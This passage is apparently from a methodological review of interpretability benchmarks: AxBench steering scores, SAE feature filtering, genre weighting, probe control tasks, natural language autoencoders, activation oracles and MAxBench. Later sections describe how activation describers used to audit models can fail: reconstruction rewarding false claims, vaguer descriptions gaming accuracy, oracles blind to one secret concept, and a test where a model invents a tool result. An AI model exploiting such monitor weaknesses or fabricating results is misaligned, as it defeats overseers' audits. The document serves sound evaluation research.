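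Their better evidence comes from features that their procedure selected but left with the original automatic labels. These features steered better than randomly chosen ones, even without the output-score filter. Both groups' labels came from the same source, so the difference must come from which features they selected, and perhaps from how clear those features' labels happened to be. They also tested 100 random features with the original labels, and these scored about as poorly as AxBench had reported. That makes it more likely that the large unfiltered gain in the other rebuttal came from its scoring procedure.

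The tuning was unusually careful. The settings were adjusted on one layer and seven forums, then tested on another layer and four further forums. But the result has not carried over to another model family, as attempts to get SAE steering to work well on Llama 3.1 8B failed.

### Better features or an easier test

Researchers can legitimately select features if they keep every concept on the list. For "past tense", a researcher might try the ten most promising features on development examples, keep the best one and score it on new examples. If none of the ten works, the method gets a low score for past tense.

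Each AxBench concept came with a single feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the test. This raises the average without improving the steering of any concept. Suppose the filter keeps 30% (an invented figure) of the 500 concepts at layer 20. The SAE then averages 0.546 on 150 concepts and has no feature for the other 350. Counting those as 0 gives an average of 0.164 over the full list, lower than the 0.293 it scored without the filter.

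Comparing this filtered average with a rival's full average can mislead. For example, an SAE might score 0.60 on one group of concepts and 0.20 on another of equal size, while a rival scores 0.90 and 0.40. If the SAE's researchers keep only the first group but copy the rival's average over both, they will report 0.60 against 0.65 and call the methods comparable, even though the rival leads by 0.30 on the concepts they kept.

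We have reason to suspect, but don't know, that the rivals do better on the retained AxBench concepts. A feature gets a high output score by making a particular token likely, so the filter favours concepts that one word can express. Most methods should do better on those concepts, as prompting apparently did on the Stack Exchange tags.

One argument for the filter is that it did not use the judge's ratings to decide which features to keep. The output score depends only on the feature and the model, and a researcher can calculate it before steering. Filtering this way is far better than deleting the concepts with the worst results. Someone who wants to know whether a feature affects the model's behaviour can also check its output score first and turn to another method when the score is low.

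AxBench and the rebuttals disagree partly because they test different things. AxBench tests how well a method can steer towards a concept that somebody else has named. The rebuttals test whether an SAE contains features that steer well and whether researchers can find them in advance, and they make a good case for both. But AxBench had already tried choosing features for its own list of concepts by how well they detected each concept in labelled examples, and steering did not improve. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose features by detection and had much more success, though they could keep the 50 best matches and drop every tag that no feature fitted. They also used different layers and sparser SAEs, so their freedom to choose concepts may not be the only reason they did better.

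Researchers could settle much of this with two further runs. In one, they would train LoRA and ReFT-r1 on the selected Stack Exchange tags. In the other, they would use the new selection methods to find the best feature for each of the 500 original concepts, then score all 500. For the filtered AxBench results, they would only need to average the rival methods' existing scores over the retained concepts.

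### Instructions from the wrong genre

A concept can also score badly because of the instructions paired with it. Wu, Yu and colleagues, some of whom built AxBench, found that steering scores differed considerably between the benchmark's text, code and math concepts.

They suggest that the cause is a mismatch between training and testing. For a math concept, the training instructions come from math datasets such as GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, while the test instructions come from Alpaca-Eval, a set of general requests. A steering vector might therefore be trained to add a concept to the solution of an arithmetic problem, then tested on adding it to an answer about which herbs can be dried. Prompting involves no training, so the mismatch should affect it less.

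If Wu, Yu and colleagues are right, AxBench has scored trained methods too low on some concepts, and part of prompting's lead reflects how well the methods handle a change of instructions. For their experiments on larger models, they rebuilt the training data so that every concept used instructions from the text genre. They present their explanation as a hypothesis and plot the scores by genre before and after the change, but they do not estimate how much of the gap the mismatch in instructions explains.

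The concepts themselves may also be part of the problem. In De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, a language model read texts written to express an AxBench concept and picked the concept from ten candidates of the same genre. Given eight texts, it picked correctly for 99.4% of text concepts, 82.8% of code concepts and 50.0% of math concepts. This test involved no steering, so a mismatch between training and test instructions cannot explain the difference. Many of the math concepts are apparently hard to recognize even in their own positive examples.

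Matching the instructions would help with the first problem, but the second requires better concepts or clearer examples. Arad and colleagues chose test instructions to match each concept's genre and understood AxBench to have done the same, so researchers who re-run the benchmark evidently need its exact instructions as well as its list of concepts.

### How the mix of genres changes the winner

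The same paper by De Schamphelaere and colleagues shows how the mix of concepts can decide a close comparison. They train a language model, which they call a MAEM, to write text that strongly activates a given direction in another model. Unlike an NLA, which describes an activation, a MAEM writes an example of text that would produce it. Anyone can check the example by running the other model on it and measuring how closely its activations match the direction.

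To test it on AxBench, they computed a difference in means for each concept from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without. The MAEM and the methods compared with it received this direction without the concept's name. GPT-5.6 Sol then read each method's output and chose the concept from ten candidates of the same genre, so guessing would score 0.10. The table shows the scores when the judge saw eight texts per concept, except for the J-lens, which turns a direction into a list of tokens and gives only one output per concept. The last column is a plain average of the three genre scores.

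| Method | Text (334) | Code (128) | Math (38) | All 500 | Genres weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 0.958 | 0.695 | 0.421 | 0.850 | 0.691 |
| NLA | 0.928 | 0.672 | 0.500 | 0.830 | 0.700 |
| J-lens | 0.853 | 0.484 | 0.237 | 0.712 | 0.525 |
| Corpus search | 0.614 | 0.211 | 0.316 | 0.488 | 0.380 |

The average over all 500 concepts gives each genre a weight proportional to its size. For the MAEM, this is

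(334 × 0.958 + 128 × 0.695 + 38 × 0.421) / 500 = 0.850

and the same calculation for the NLA gives 0.830. If the genres count equally, the averages become

(0.958 + 0.695 + 0.421) / 3 = 0.691 for the MAEM
(0.928 + 0.672 + 0.500) / 3 = 0.700 for the NLA

and the NLA comes out ahead, although no individual score has changed. Math makes up 7.6% of the list but gets a third of the weight in the second average. If text and code kept their present proportions, the NLA would take the lead once math made up about 26% of the list.

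Both gaps are small. The MAEM identified 425 of the 500 concepts and the NLA 415. In math, the NLA identified 19 of 38 and the MAEM 16, and one more correct math answer from the MAEM would have tied the two methods in the equally weighted average. With 38 concepts, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08, as large as the gap between the methods in math. When the judge received only one text per concept, the MAEM led on both averages.

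De Schamphelaere and colleagues do not claim that the MAEM beats the NLA. On the 334 text concepts, the MAEM led by 3.0 percentage points with a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and they report the two as level over all 500. On a separate set of 119 persona behaviours from Anthropic's Model-Written Evaluations, the NLA led by 2.0 points, with a p-value of 0.45. Their finding that both methods beat the J-lens and corpus search is much more secure and holds under either weighting.

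The right average depends on the claim being made. The average over all 500 concepts suits a claim about concepts that resemble a random draw from the feature labels, two-thirds of which are about ordinary text. An average that weights the three genres equally suits a claim about text, code and math as separate abilities, but 38 concepts are too few to represent math. A benchmark designed for that claim would need a similar number of concepts in each genre.

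The main results cover only the 334 text concepts, where the MAEM scores 0.958 instead of 0.850. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report the other genres in an appendix and say they separated them because performance differed so much. The low scores for genuine math examples support this decision, since failure on concepts that the judge often cannot recognize is weak evidence against a method. Still, their stated reason depends on the results, and readers who see only the main table will get a more favourable picture of every method in it.

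### Which AxBench concepts later papers used

A score "on AxBench" can cover all of the benchmark's concepts, some of them or none. The table shows how the papers discussed here chose their concepts. RePS, the steering method that Wu, Yu and colleagues introduce, trains a model to prefer answers that contain the concept when steering is on.

| Experiment | AxBench concepts | How they were chosen |
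|---|---|---|
| RePS on Gemma 2 | 500 per task | Complete lists for all four tasks |
| SAE output-score filter | 500 per layer before filtering | Pairs above a threshold; number kept not stated |
| MAEM, full comparison | 500 | All three genres |
| MAEM, main comparison | 334 | Text genre only |
| RePS on Gemma 3 | 100 | Drawn from one of the four lists to save computing time |
| RePS, candidates for tuning | 10 | Random sample |
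| RePS, final tuning set | 3 | The three of those ten that best tracked the average |
| Stack Exchange relabelling | 0 | Replaced by the 50 best feature-tag pairs in each setting |

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether steering could suppress 20 rules such as "Use only capital letters". They wrote these rules for this test, so the results are not AxBench scores even though they appear in the same paper.

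On the 500 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a steering vector trained with RePS scored 0.892, and one trained in the ordinary way scored 0.788. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, with 100 concepts, the scores were 1.230 and 1.219. With the standard deviation of 0.3 used in the earlier examples, the standard error for 100 concepts would be 0.03, so a gap of 0.011 is far too small to show that either is better. Wu, Yu and colleagues think a more thorough search for good settings helped both versions, but they also changed the model, the concept list, the training data and the maximum answer length, so it is hard to tell why the lead shrank.

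Their three tuning concepts had to guide about 1,000 training runs, and a larger set would have taken too much compute. Choosing concepts that follow the average is more sensible than taking three at random. However, they chose them using vectors trained by RePS, so the three are typical for RePS and may be less typical for its rivals. When they repeated some runs with new random seeds, the highest steering scores differed by at most 0.05. Like the repeated SAE tests, this leaves out the noise from the choice of concepts.

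A paper that uses a subset of concepts should publish the list, the rule used to choose it, and the score of at least one unchanged baseline on both the subset and the full list. Readers can then tell whether the subset is easier.

### An earlier case from image classification

Explanations of image classifiers can also depend on the labelled images used to produce them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied methods that run a trained classifier on a second set of images labelled with concepts, called the probe dataset, and explain the classifier's decisions in terms of those concepts. When they switched the probe dataset from ADE20K to Pascal and kept the classifier the same, the explanations changed substantially.

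The explanations had to change somewhat, because a method can only use concepts that someone has labelled. But a user who saw only one of the explanations would take it for a fact about the classifier, without knowing how much it depended on the choice of images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. That advice is harder to follow for language models, because their training data cover almost everything.

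They also found that many of the labelled concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, and argued that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. That rule makes sense for someone who wants a trustworthy explanation of a single decision, but in a benchmark it would remove the concepts on which methods are most likely to fail and raise the average score of every method that had trouble with them.

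## Tests that a method can pass without reading the model

On some tests, a method can get the right answers without using what the model represents, and a better concept list doesn't fix this. A probe may memorize its training words, and a describer may answer from general knowledge or from the text that produced the activation. Researchers check for this with controls, such as a meaningless version of the task or another method that has no access to the activations.

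### Random labels and random concepts

The best-known control comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers at the time often trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech from its activation, and took high accuracy as evidence that the model represented parts of speech. But a probe with enough parameters could learn separately that "house" is a noun and "bring" is a verb. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "house" might always be 7 and "bring" always 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. A language model has no reason to represent them, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They defined

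selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a small probe scores 0.96 on parts of speech and 0.70 on the random labels, while a large probe scores 0.97 and 0.92. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are 0.26 and 0.05. The large probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but that accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern on ELMo, an early language model, where linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and far more selective.

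This selectivity compares one probe's results on two tasks, whereas Mueller and colleagues used steering to measure selectivity across concepts. A method can have either kind without the other. The control exposes memorization, but it does not expose a shortcut that predicts the label, such as the vocabulary that AxBench's word counter used.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, applied the same idea to faithfulness measures. They studied image classifiers, where each explanation consists of a set of concept directions and a number for how much each concept matters to each class. A faithfulness measure uses the explanation to predict the classifier's output and compares the prediction with the real output. They started with a perfect explanation, taken from the classifier's final layer, then randomized the importance numbers, and finally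 randomized the concepts too. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step.

Two earlier measures failed. One does not use the importance numbers, so it gave a perfect score whether they were right or random. The other, in one of its two versions, reproduced the classifier's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the random one. It trains a network with about a million parameters to map concepts to outputs, and that network, like a large probe, can probably do much of the computation that is then attributed to the concepts.

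Kumar and Ahuja's own measure worked as it should, but they designed it to have the same linear form as the classifier's final layer, so the perfect explanation was bound to do well. The choice of statistic still mattered. With random importance numbers, the explanation gave the right top class for 97.5% of images, but the correlation between its ranking of all the classes and the classifier's fell from 1.00 to 0.13.

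### How activation describers are trained

An activation oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each token of the original text, which researchers fill with that token's activation. Training requires questions with known answers, and researchers usually get these from the original text, which they can read but the oracle can't. Karvonen and colleagues also trained their oracle to reproduce surrounding text from activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this improved its later answers. An oracle could therefore do well on much of its training by recovering the text and answering from it.

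An NLA needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Claude reads a snippet of text that stops at a random point and writes a short summary.
2. One copy of the target model learns to write this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token. Another copy, cut off at the layer under study, learns to produce the activation from the summary. This stage is the warm start.
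3. The first copy then writes several descriptions of each new activation, and reinforcement learning rewards those from which the second copy rebuilds the activation most accurately.
4. The second copy trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error.

A penalty keeps the descriptions close to the style of the warm start, since nothing else in the objective requires readable English. Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

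1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's reconstruction gave 0.15, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs were at 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Answering from the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two older describers. LIT reads the activations of every token and, much like an activation oracle, is trained to answer questions about them. Patchscopes puts a single activation into the prompt of a model that hasn't been trained for the task. Earlier papers had tested both on factual relations like those Hernandez and colleagues collected, such as a country and its currency.

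Li and colleagues gave the same questions to the ordinary model, along with the original text and no activations. They also trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activations, and had the ordinary model answer from the rebuilt text. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Relation | LIT | Patchscopes | Original text | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
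| Food and country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete and position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete and sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product and company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star and constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On a second model, Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61 for LIT, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for the original text. LIT never saw the text, so it must have got something from the activations. But it may have got only the words "United States" and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge, which would score the same on these relations as reading the currency from the activations.

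LIT did beat the text-only answers on both relations about athletes, by a statistically significant margin. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, which accepted an answer only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens. The ordinary model tends to write longer answers than LIT, which learned during training to be brief.

To separate the describer's knowledge from the target's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on three versions of a set of biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In the original version, the attributes fit the stereotype of the person's name. The shuffled version reassigned the attributes at random, and the fantasy version used made-up names and attributes. LIT named the right country for 72% of people in the original version, 3% in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version, compared with 36%,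 2% and none for the text-only model. When LIT read activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts that model had learned.

The most informative comparison uses a larger fantasy dataset and a describer that had been trained on facts about the invented people. LIT's accuracy averaged 0.24 over the six attributes when the target model had also been trained on these facts, and 0.27 when it had not. Training the target on the facts made no visible difference, so the answers presumably came from the describer. Some of the answers were guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

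The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the facts, but the activations they read may not have contained them. In the larger dataset, a probe trained directly on the activations averaged only 0.25 on people it had not seen in training. A describer may have failed partly because the activations contained little information about the facts.

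Li and colleagues also did not test activation oracles or NLAs. Oracles are trained more broadly than LIT, and Karvonen and colleagues' oracle recovered secret words that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests they used to measure how informative NLA descriptions are. They therefore use those tests to compare NLAs with each other, not to show that an NLA finds something a reader of the text would miss.

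Li and colleagues suggest building tests from questions that the describer and the target answer differently when given the same text. If the describer switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, it has probably read them. A text-only baseline takes less work and suits any existing benchmark. For a describer, the baseline should go through the same training with text in place of activations, as Li and colleagues did in part of their experiment, so that both models are trained to give short answers.

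### An NLA that learned from false claims

Scoring by reconstruction requires neither questions nor a judge, so it seems to avoid these problems. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests it by corrupting the warm start. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's usual summaries and the other from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages.

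Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning. Claude split their descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged how many were plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
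| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA almost caught up in reconstruction, but more than 99% of its claims remained implausible. In the ordinary NLA, reconstruction improved while the share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds.

The researchers offer two possible explanations. The first is that the last token may be most of what the second network needs, and Claude nearly always quoted that token correctly even when it invented everything else. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last token, reached 0.67, which supports this explanation. The second is that the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the second network can learn to decode. If Claude invented Portuguese villages whenever a text was about crafts, "Portuguese villages" would work as a code for crafts.

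Reinforcement learning removed text that carried no information. When Claude ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of 780 training steps. But reinforcement learning provides little incentive to correct a false sentence that helps with reconstruction.

Bazzani and Mossing found that a network given the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, could rebuild Qwen3-8B's activations well enough to explain 0.64 of the variance. An NLA that they modified to read 12 neighbouring activations at once explained about 0.8, but its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Quoting the text is an effective way to rebuild an activation, but an auditor already has the text. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* mentions a forum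 post with a similar result, in which a model that never saw the activation wrote descriptions from the text that worked about as well as the NLA's.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such results follow from the criterion itself. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to identify the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without much effect on the score. This fits the earlier finding that NLA descriptions picked out the right activation every time but barely distinguished true accounts from fluent ones with one false claim.

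Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report some counterevidence. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the trend was too noisy to check individual claims. They also edited a description of an unfinished couplet, replacing references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, and used the second network to turn the edit into a steering vector. About half the time, the steered model no longer made its planned rhyme with "rabbit". This is good evidence that the description named something the model was using, but it comes from changing the model and observing its behavior. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the reconstruction score alone would not have provided this evidence.

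A reconstruction score therefore needs a control, as a probe's accuracy does. The ordinary NLA scored 0.70 and the false one 0.68, and the difference of 0.02 is a better estimate of how much the score depends on true claims. The estimate is rough because the false NLA still got the last token right, and the experiment covers only one small model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made plausible claims far more often (64% for themes and 24% for specific details), but it explained only 0.61 of the variance. Ranking the three NLAs by reconstruction would therefore put the most truthful one last.

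### Tests that move in different directions

Bazzani and Mossing scored their NLAs on a wider range of tasks. Three of their tests resemble an audit:

- Latent knowledge: the description should reveal something about a text's author that the model can't reliably report when asked. They used the age group of bloggers, the historical period of books and the native language of students writing in English.
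- Influence of a hint: the model sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answers wrongly, the description should reveal whether the mark was the reason. The researchers find the true answer by removing the mark and asking again.
- Fabrication: a broken tool makes a clerical task impossible, and the model invents a result. The description should show that the result is invented.

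The latent-knowledge test includes a text-only control. Qwen3-8B, the model under study, guessed each attribute either from the text or from the NLA's descriptions, using 32 wordings of the question. The descriptions gave better accuracy for almost every wording, though a stronger model can do well from the text alone. This is more convincing than a test without a baseline, but some of the advantage could come from practice, because the NLA had learned from thousands of summaries to comment on a text's character and the ordinary Qwen had not.

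The auxiliary tests are simpler. They include finding the secret words of 20 models, naming a technique that could have produced an answer to a maths problem, and making accurate claims about the text.

Another auxiliary test uses 58 concepts that researchers inject into the activations. For each concept, Claude wrote 64 pairs of passages, from which the researchers computed a steering vector. They added the vector at layer 12 while Qwen read unrelated web documents, had the NLA describe the resulting activation at layer 24, and asked a judge whether the description drifted towards the concept. They left out xylophones because that vector did not make Qwen write about them. Someone who read only the document could not name the injected concept, which makes this one of the cleanest tests of whether a describer uses the activation. But an injected vector is stronger and simpler than most naturally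 occurring states, so a describer that passes may still miss a concept that the model activates by itself.

All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, they went different ways, even though reconstruction kept improving:

| Test | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| Secret words | rose for most of training |
| Injected concepts | rose for most of training |
| Blogger's age | stayed flat |
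| Influence of a hint | stayed flat |
| Book's historical period | fell |
| Technique in a maths problem | fell |

These trends are averages over 12 runs, with three random seeds for each of four versions of the NLA. A team that used only one of the tests would have drawn a conclusion that held for that test but not for describers in general. With only secret words, it would have kept training to the end, and with only maths, it would have stopped early. With only the hint test, it might have concluded that most of the training was pointless.

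Bazzani and Mossing suggest several reasons for the split. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without a hint. They cite an experiment by Karvonen and others in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A book's period may be present in the activation but contribute too little to reconstruction, so the NLA replaces it with details that contribute more. Secret words and injected concepts may take longer to learn.

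The best choice for other settings also depended on the test. To save computing time, the researchers averaged activations over a stretch of text before describing them. Longer stretches made secret words harder to find, because those words appeared mostly in descriptions from the start of the model's turn, but made fabrications easier to find until the stretch extended past the invented passage.

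A describer can game a test of accuracy by making vaguer claims. Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve the NLA by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For example, "Korean language club" became "Korean language or cultural participation". Doing it only briefly at the end of training improved accuracy with much less vagueness, but made the NLA less sensitive to injected concepts. Measuring only the accuracy of claims would not have revealed either side effect.

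### Blindness to a single concept

A describer's performance can also vary greatly between concepts within the same test. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports oracles that often failed to name one concept but could still name others. Probes could detect that concept both in the studied model's activations and inside the oracle. The experiments used five secret words and one 8-billion-parameter model, so they show that this failure can occur, but not how common it is.

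A failure on one concept would barely change an average over many. If an oracle scores 0.90 on each of 50 concepts and then drops to 0 on one of them, its mean falls only to 0.88. If the 50 concepts were drawn at random from a library of 500, the test would have only a 10% chance of including the failed concept and showing any drop at all.

Larger samples reduce noise in a comparison of methods, but they give little protection against a method failing on one important concept. An auditor using a describer to look for deception has to test it on deception, using examples with known answers, and report that score separately. Running a probe for the same concept alongside the describer also helps. If the probe detects the concept but the describer's output never mentions it, the omission is not evidence that the concept is absent.

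## Comparing scores across models

Most results so far come from one or two models, so readers will want to know whether a method works as well on others. But the same method can score 0.60 on two models for different reasons. One model may lack a concept that the other has, or may spread it over several directions where the other uses one. The layer that suits one model may be a poor choice for the other. The test often changes too, because researchers draw concepts or write texts separately for each model. Prompting complicates the comparison further, because more capable models tend to follow instructions better, whatever their activations look like.

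### AxBench by model and layer

Wu and colleagues tested two sizes of Gemma 2 at two layers each. These are some of the average steering scores, out of 2:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
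| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting rises from about 0.7 to 1.07, while ReFT-r1 never exceeds 0.633. Because each column uses its own list of 500 concepts, we can't conclude from these scores alone that a larger model helps prompting but not learned directions. The share of text concepts ranges from 63.4% to 71.6%, but that difference matters little by itself. If a method scored 0.70 on text and 0.40 on code and math, the difference would move its average by only 0.02. The lists may also differ in how clear or specific their labels are, which nobody has measured.

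The SAEs differ as well. Those for the smaller model come from the version without instruction training. Wu and colleagues name one SAE for each model, with about 16,000 features for the smaller model and about 131,000 for the larger. The SAEs' detection scores fell from 0.735 and 0.755 on the smaller model to 0.631 and 0.659 on the larger, and model size is only one of several possible causes.

The word counter never uses activations, yet its AUROC ranges from 0.904 to 0.931 across the four columns, which gives a rough idea of how much the detection test itself varies. Chance explains some of this variation, but the texts also differ because the model under study writes the ordinary negatives. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two models in another method's AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the method works better on one of them.

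Whether ReFT-r1 steers the larger model better than the smaller one depends on which layers we compare. At layer 20, it scores 0.509 on the smaller model and 0.630 on the larger. But layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers and only about halfway through the larger model's 42. Layer 31 of the larger model is closer in relative depth to layer 20 of the smaller one, and ReFT-r1 scores 0.401 there.

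Matching the depth would not fully solve this, because the best layer can vary between concepts in a single model. Bazzani and Mossing found six secret words, including "snow" and "flag", that their NLA named more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. A version that reads 28 layers at once did about as well as the original or better on their tests, so reading many layers might make scores depend less on the choice of layer.

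Some evidence suggests that the two Gemma models arrange concepts similarly. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 directions for the same concepts in both models, then fitted a single linear map, plus a constant vector, to translate one model's directions into the other's. On concepts left out of the fitting, directions translated from the smaller model to the larger scored 0.974 for detection and 0.541 for steering, compared with 0.966 and 0.630 for directions trained in the larger model. Translating from the larger model to the smaller kept a similar share of the steering score. But the two models belong to the same family, so models from different developers may not match as well.

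### Six concepts on four models

*MAxBench* (September 2026) avoids the problem of separate lists by using the same six concepts for every model: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. Each concept has many values, such as "lion" for animals or "Tuesday" for days of the week. A language model wrote 100 sentences for each value, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt", and the researchers saved the activation just before the last word.

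The comparison covered ten methods. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 each find a single direction. Five others find a flat region with its own centre, including a version of difference in means that compares every pair of values. One method combines SAE features, and another chooses among 9,000 clusters fitted to general text. The last fits a curve through ordered values and was tested only on days.

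To find out what a region contains, they sample from it:

1. They draw a random point: the region's centre plus a random amount of each of its directions.
2. While the model answers an ordinary instruction, they replace its activation with a blend, (1 − α) × activation + α × point. The strength α shrinks as the answer gets longer.
3. They repeat this for 30 points on each of five test instructions, which gives 150 answers.
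4. An LLM judge grades the answers and lists every value they mention.

A good region should be exclusive, meaning that its points produce only the intended concept, and complete, meaning that together they cover the whole concept. To measure exclusivity, the judge rates the concept's presence from 0 to 2. Like AxBench's ratings, this rating does not measure side effects on other concepts.

The completeness score is based on the entropy of the answers, which is highest when they mention all values equally often. If half of the answers mention Monday and half Tuesday, the entropy is ln 2 = 0.69. The maximum for seven days is ln 7 = 1.95, so the normalized value is 0.36. Because days have no subcategories, the researchers double this value to get 0.71 out of 2. For animals, they instead add one entropy for individual species and another for categories such as birds and fish.

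The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two ratings and the usual fluency and relevance ratings. It averages each rating over many answers before combining them, whereas AxBench combines the ratings for each answer and then averages the results, so the two scales aren't comparable. On Gemma-3-1B, the single-direction difference in means scores 0.41 by AxBench's formula and 1.04 by the new one, and the difference is mostly due to this change in order. The table shows the new score averaged over concepts.

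| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Difference in means, region | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Factor analysis, region | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Cluster | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
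| Random points around the centre | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

### Which rankings held

All five flat-region methods beat both single-direction methods on every model, although on Llama the smallest gap was only 0.07. On every model, regions centred on the concept's mean activation also did better than regions centred on zero.

Part of the advantage may come from the sampling. For a single direction, the random amounts are drawn from a normal distribution centred at zero, so unless the researchers restricted the draws, about half of the points would have steered away from the concept. The result is therefore good evidence that these regions suit this kind of sampling, but weaker evidence that single directions represent the concepts badly.

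Difference in means also beat ReFT-r1 on all four models. AxBench found the opposite, with ReFT-r1 scoring more than twice as high in steering. Difference in means was also ahead on the rating for the concept's presence, so rewarding diversity doesn't fully explain the reversal. But the two benchmarks use different concepts, models, training examples and ways of changing the activation, so we can't tell which of these differences caused it.

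Other rankings changed with the model. Prompting was best on the three larger models but second to last of the methods in the table on Gemma-3-1B. Its rating for the concept's presence was 0.67 on Gemma-3-1B and at least 1.95 on the others. Because the concepts were the same for every model, this is better evidence than AxBench's columns that prompting improves with capability. Clusters came second on Qwen but ranked below SAEs on Llama and Gemma-3-27B. Random points around the centre did nearly as well as the flat regions on Gemma-3-1B but badly on the other models. Someone who tested only Gemma-3-1B might have concluded that only the centre matters.

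Results for a single concept were even less consistent. For the concept of days, clusters scored 1.55 on Qwen and 0.32 on Llama. The curve scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, the best of any method, but 1.71 on Llama, below prompting and all five flat-region methods.

The models may also differ in how easily the method can steer them. Gemma-3-1B was the worst at predicting the missing last word (it ranked the start of the correct plant's name first for only 40% of the sentences), yet the flat regions scored highest on it. The researchers used one layer per model, chosen partly because SAEs were available there. That layer was about 60% of the way through Llama and 85% through Gemma-3-27B, so some differences between models may be differences between layers.

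### How much six concepts can support

The researchers refitted each region on ten different subsets of the data, leaving out some values or a whole category each time. For the concept of days on Llama, the difference-in-means region's score had a standard deviation of 0.01 across these subsets, compared with 0.47 across all six concepts. The score therefore depends far more on the choice of concepts than on the choice of examples within a concept.

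If the score differences between two methods have a standard deviation of 0.3 across concepts, six concepts give a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% margin of ±0.31, though the real standard deviation could be larger. That margin is small enough to separate prompting from difference-in-means regions on Llama, where the gap is 0.49, but too large to rank the five flat-region methods, whose averages on any one model differ by at most 0.10. If the concepts were independent, a method that beat another on all six would have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03.

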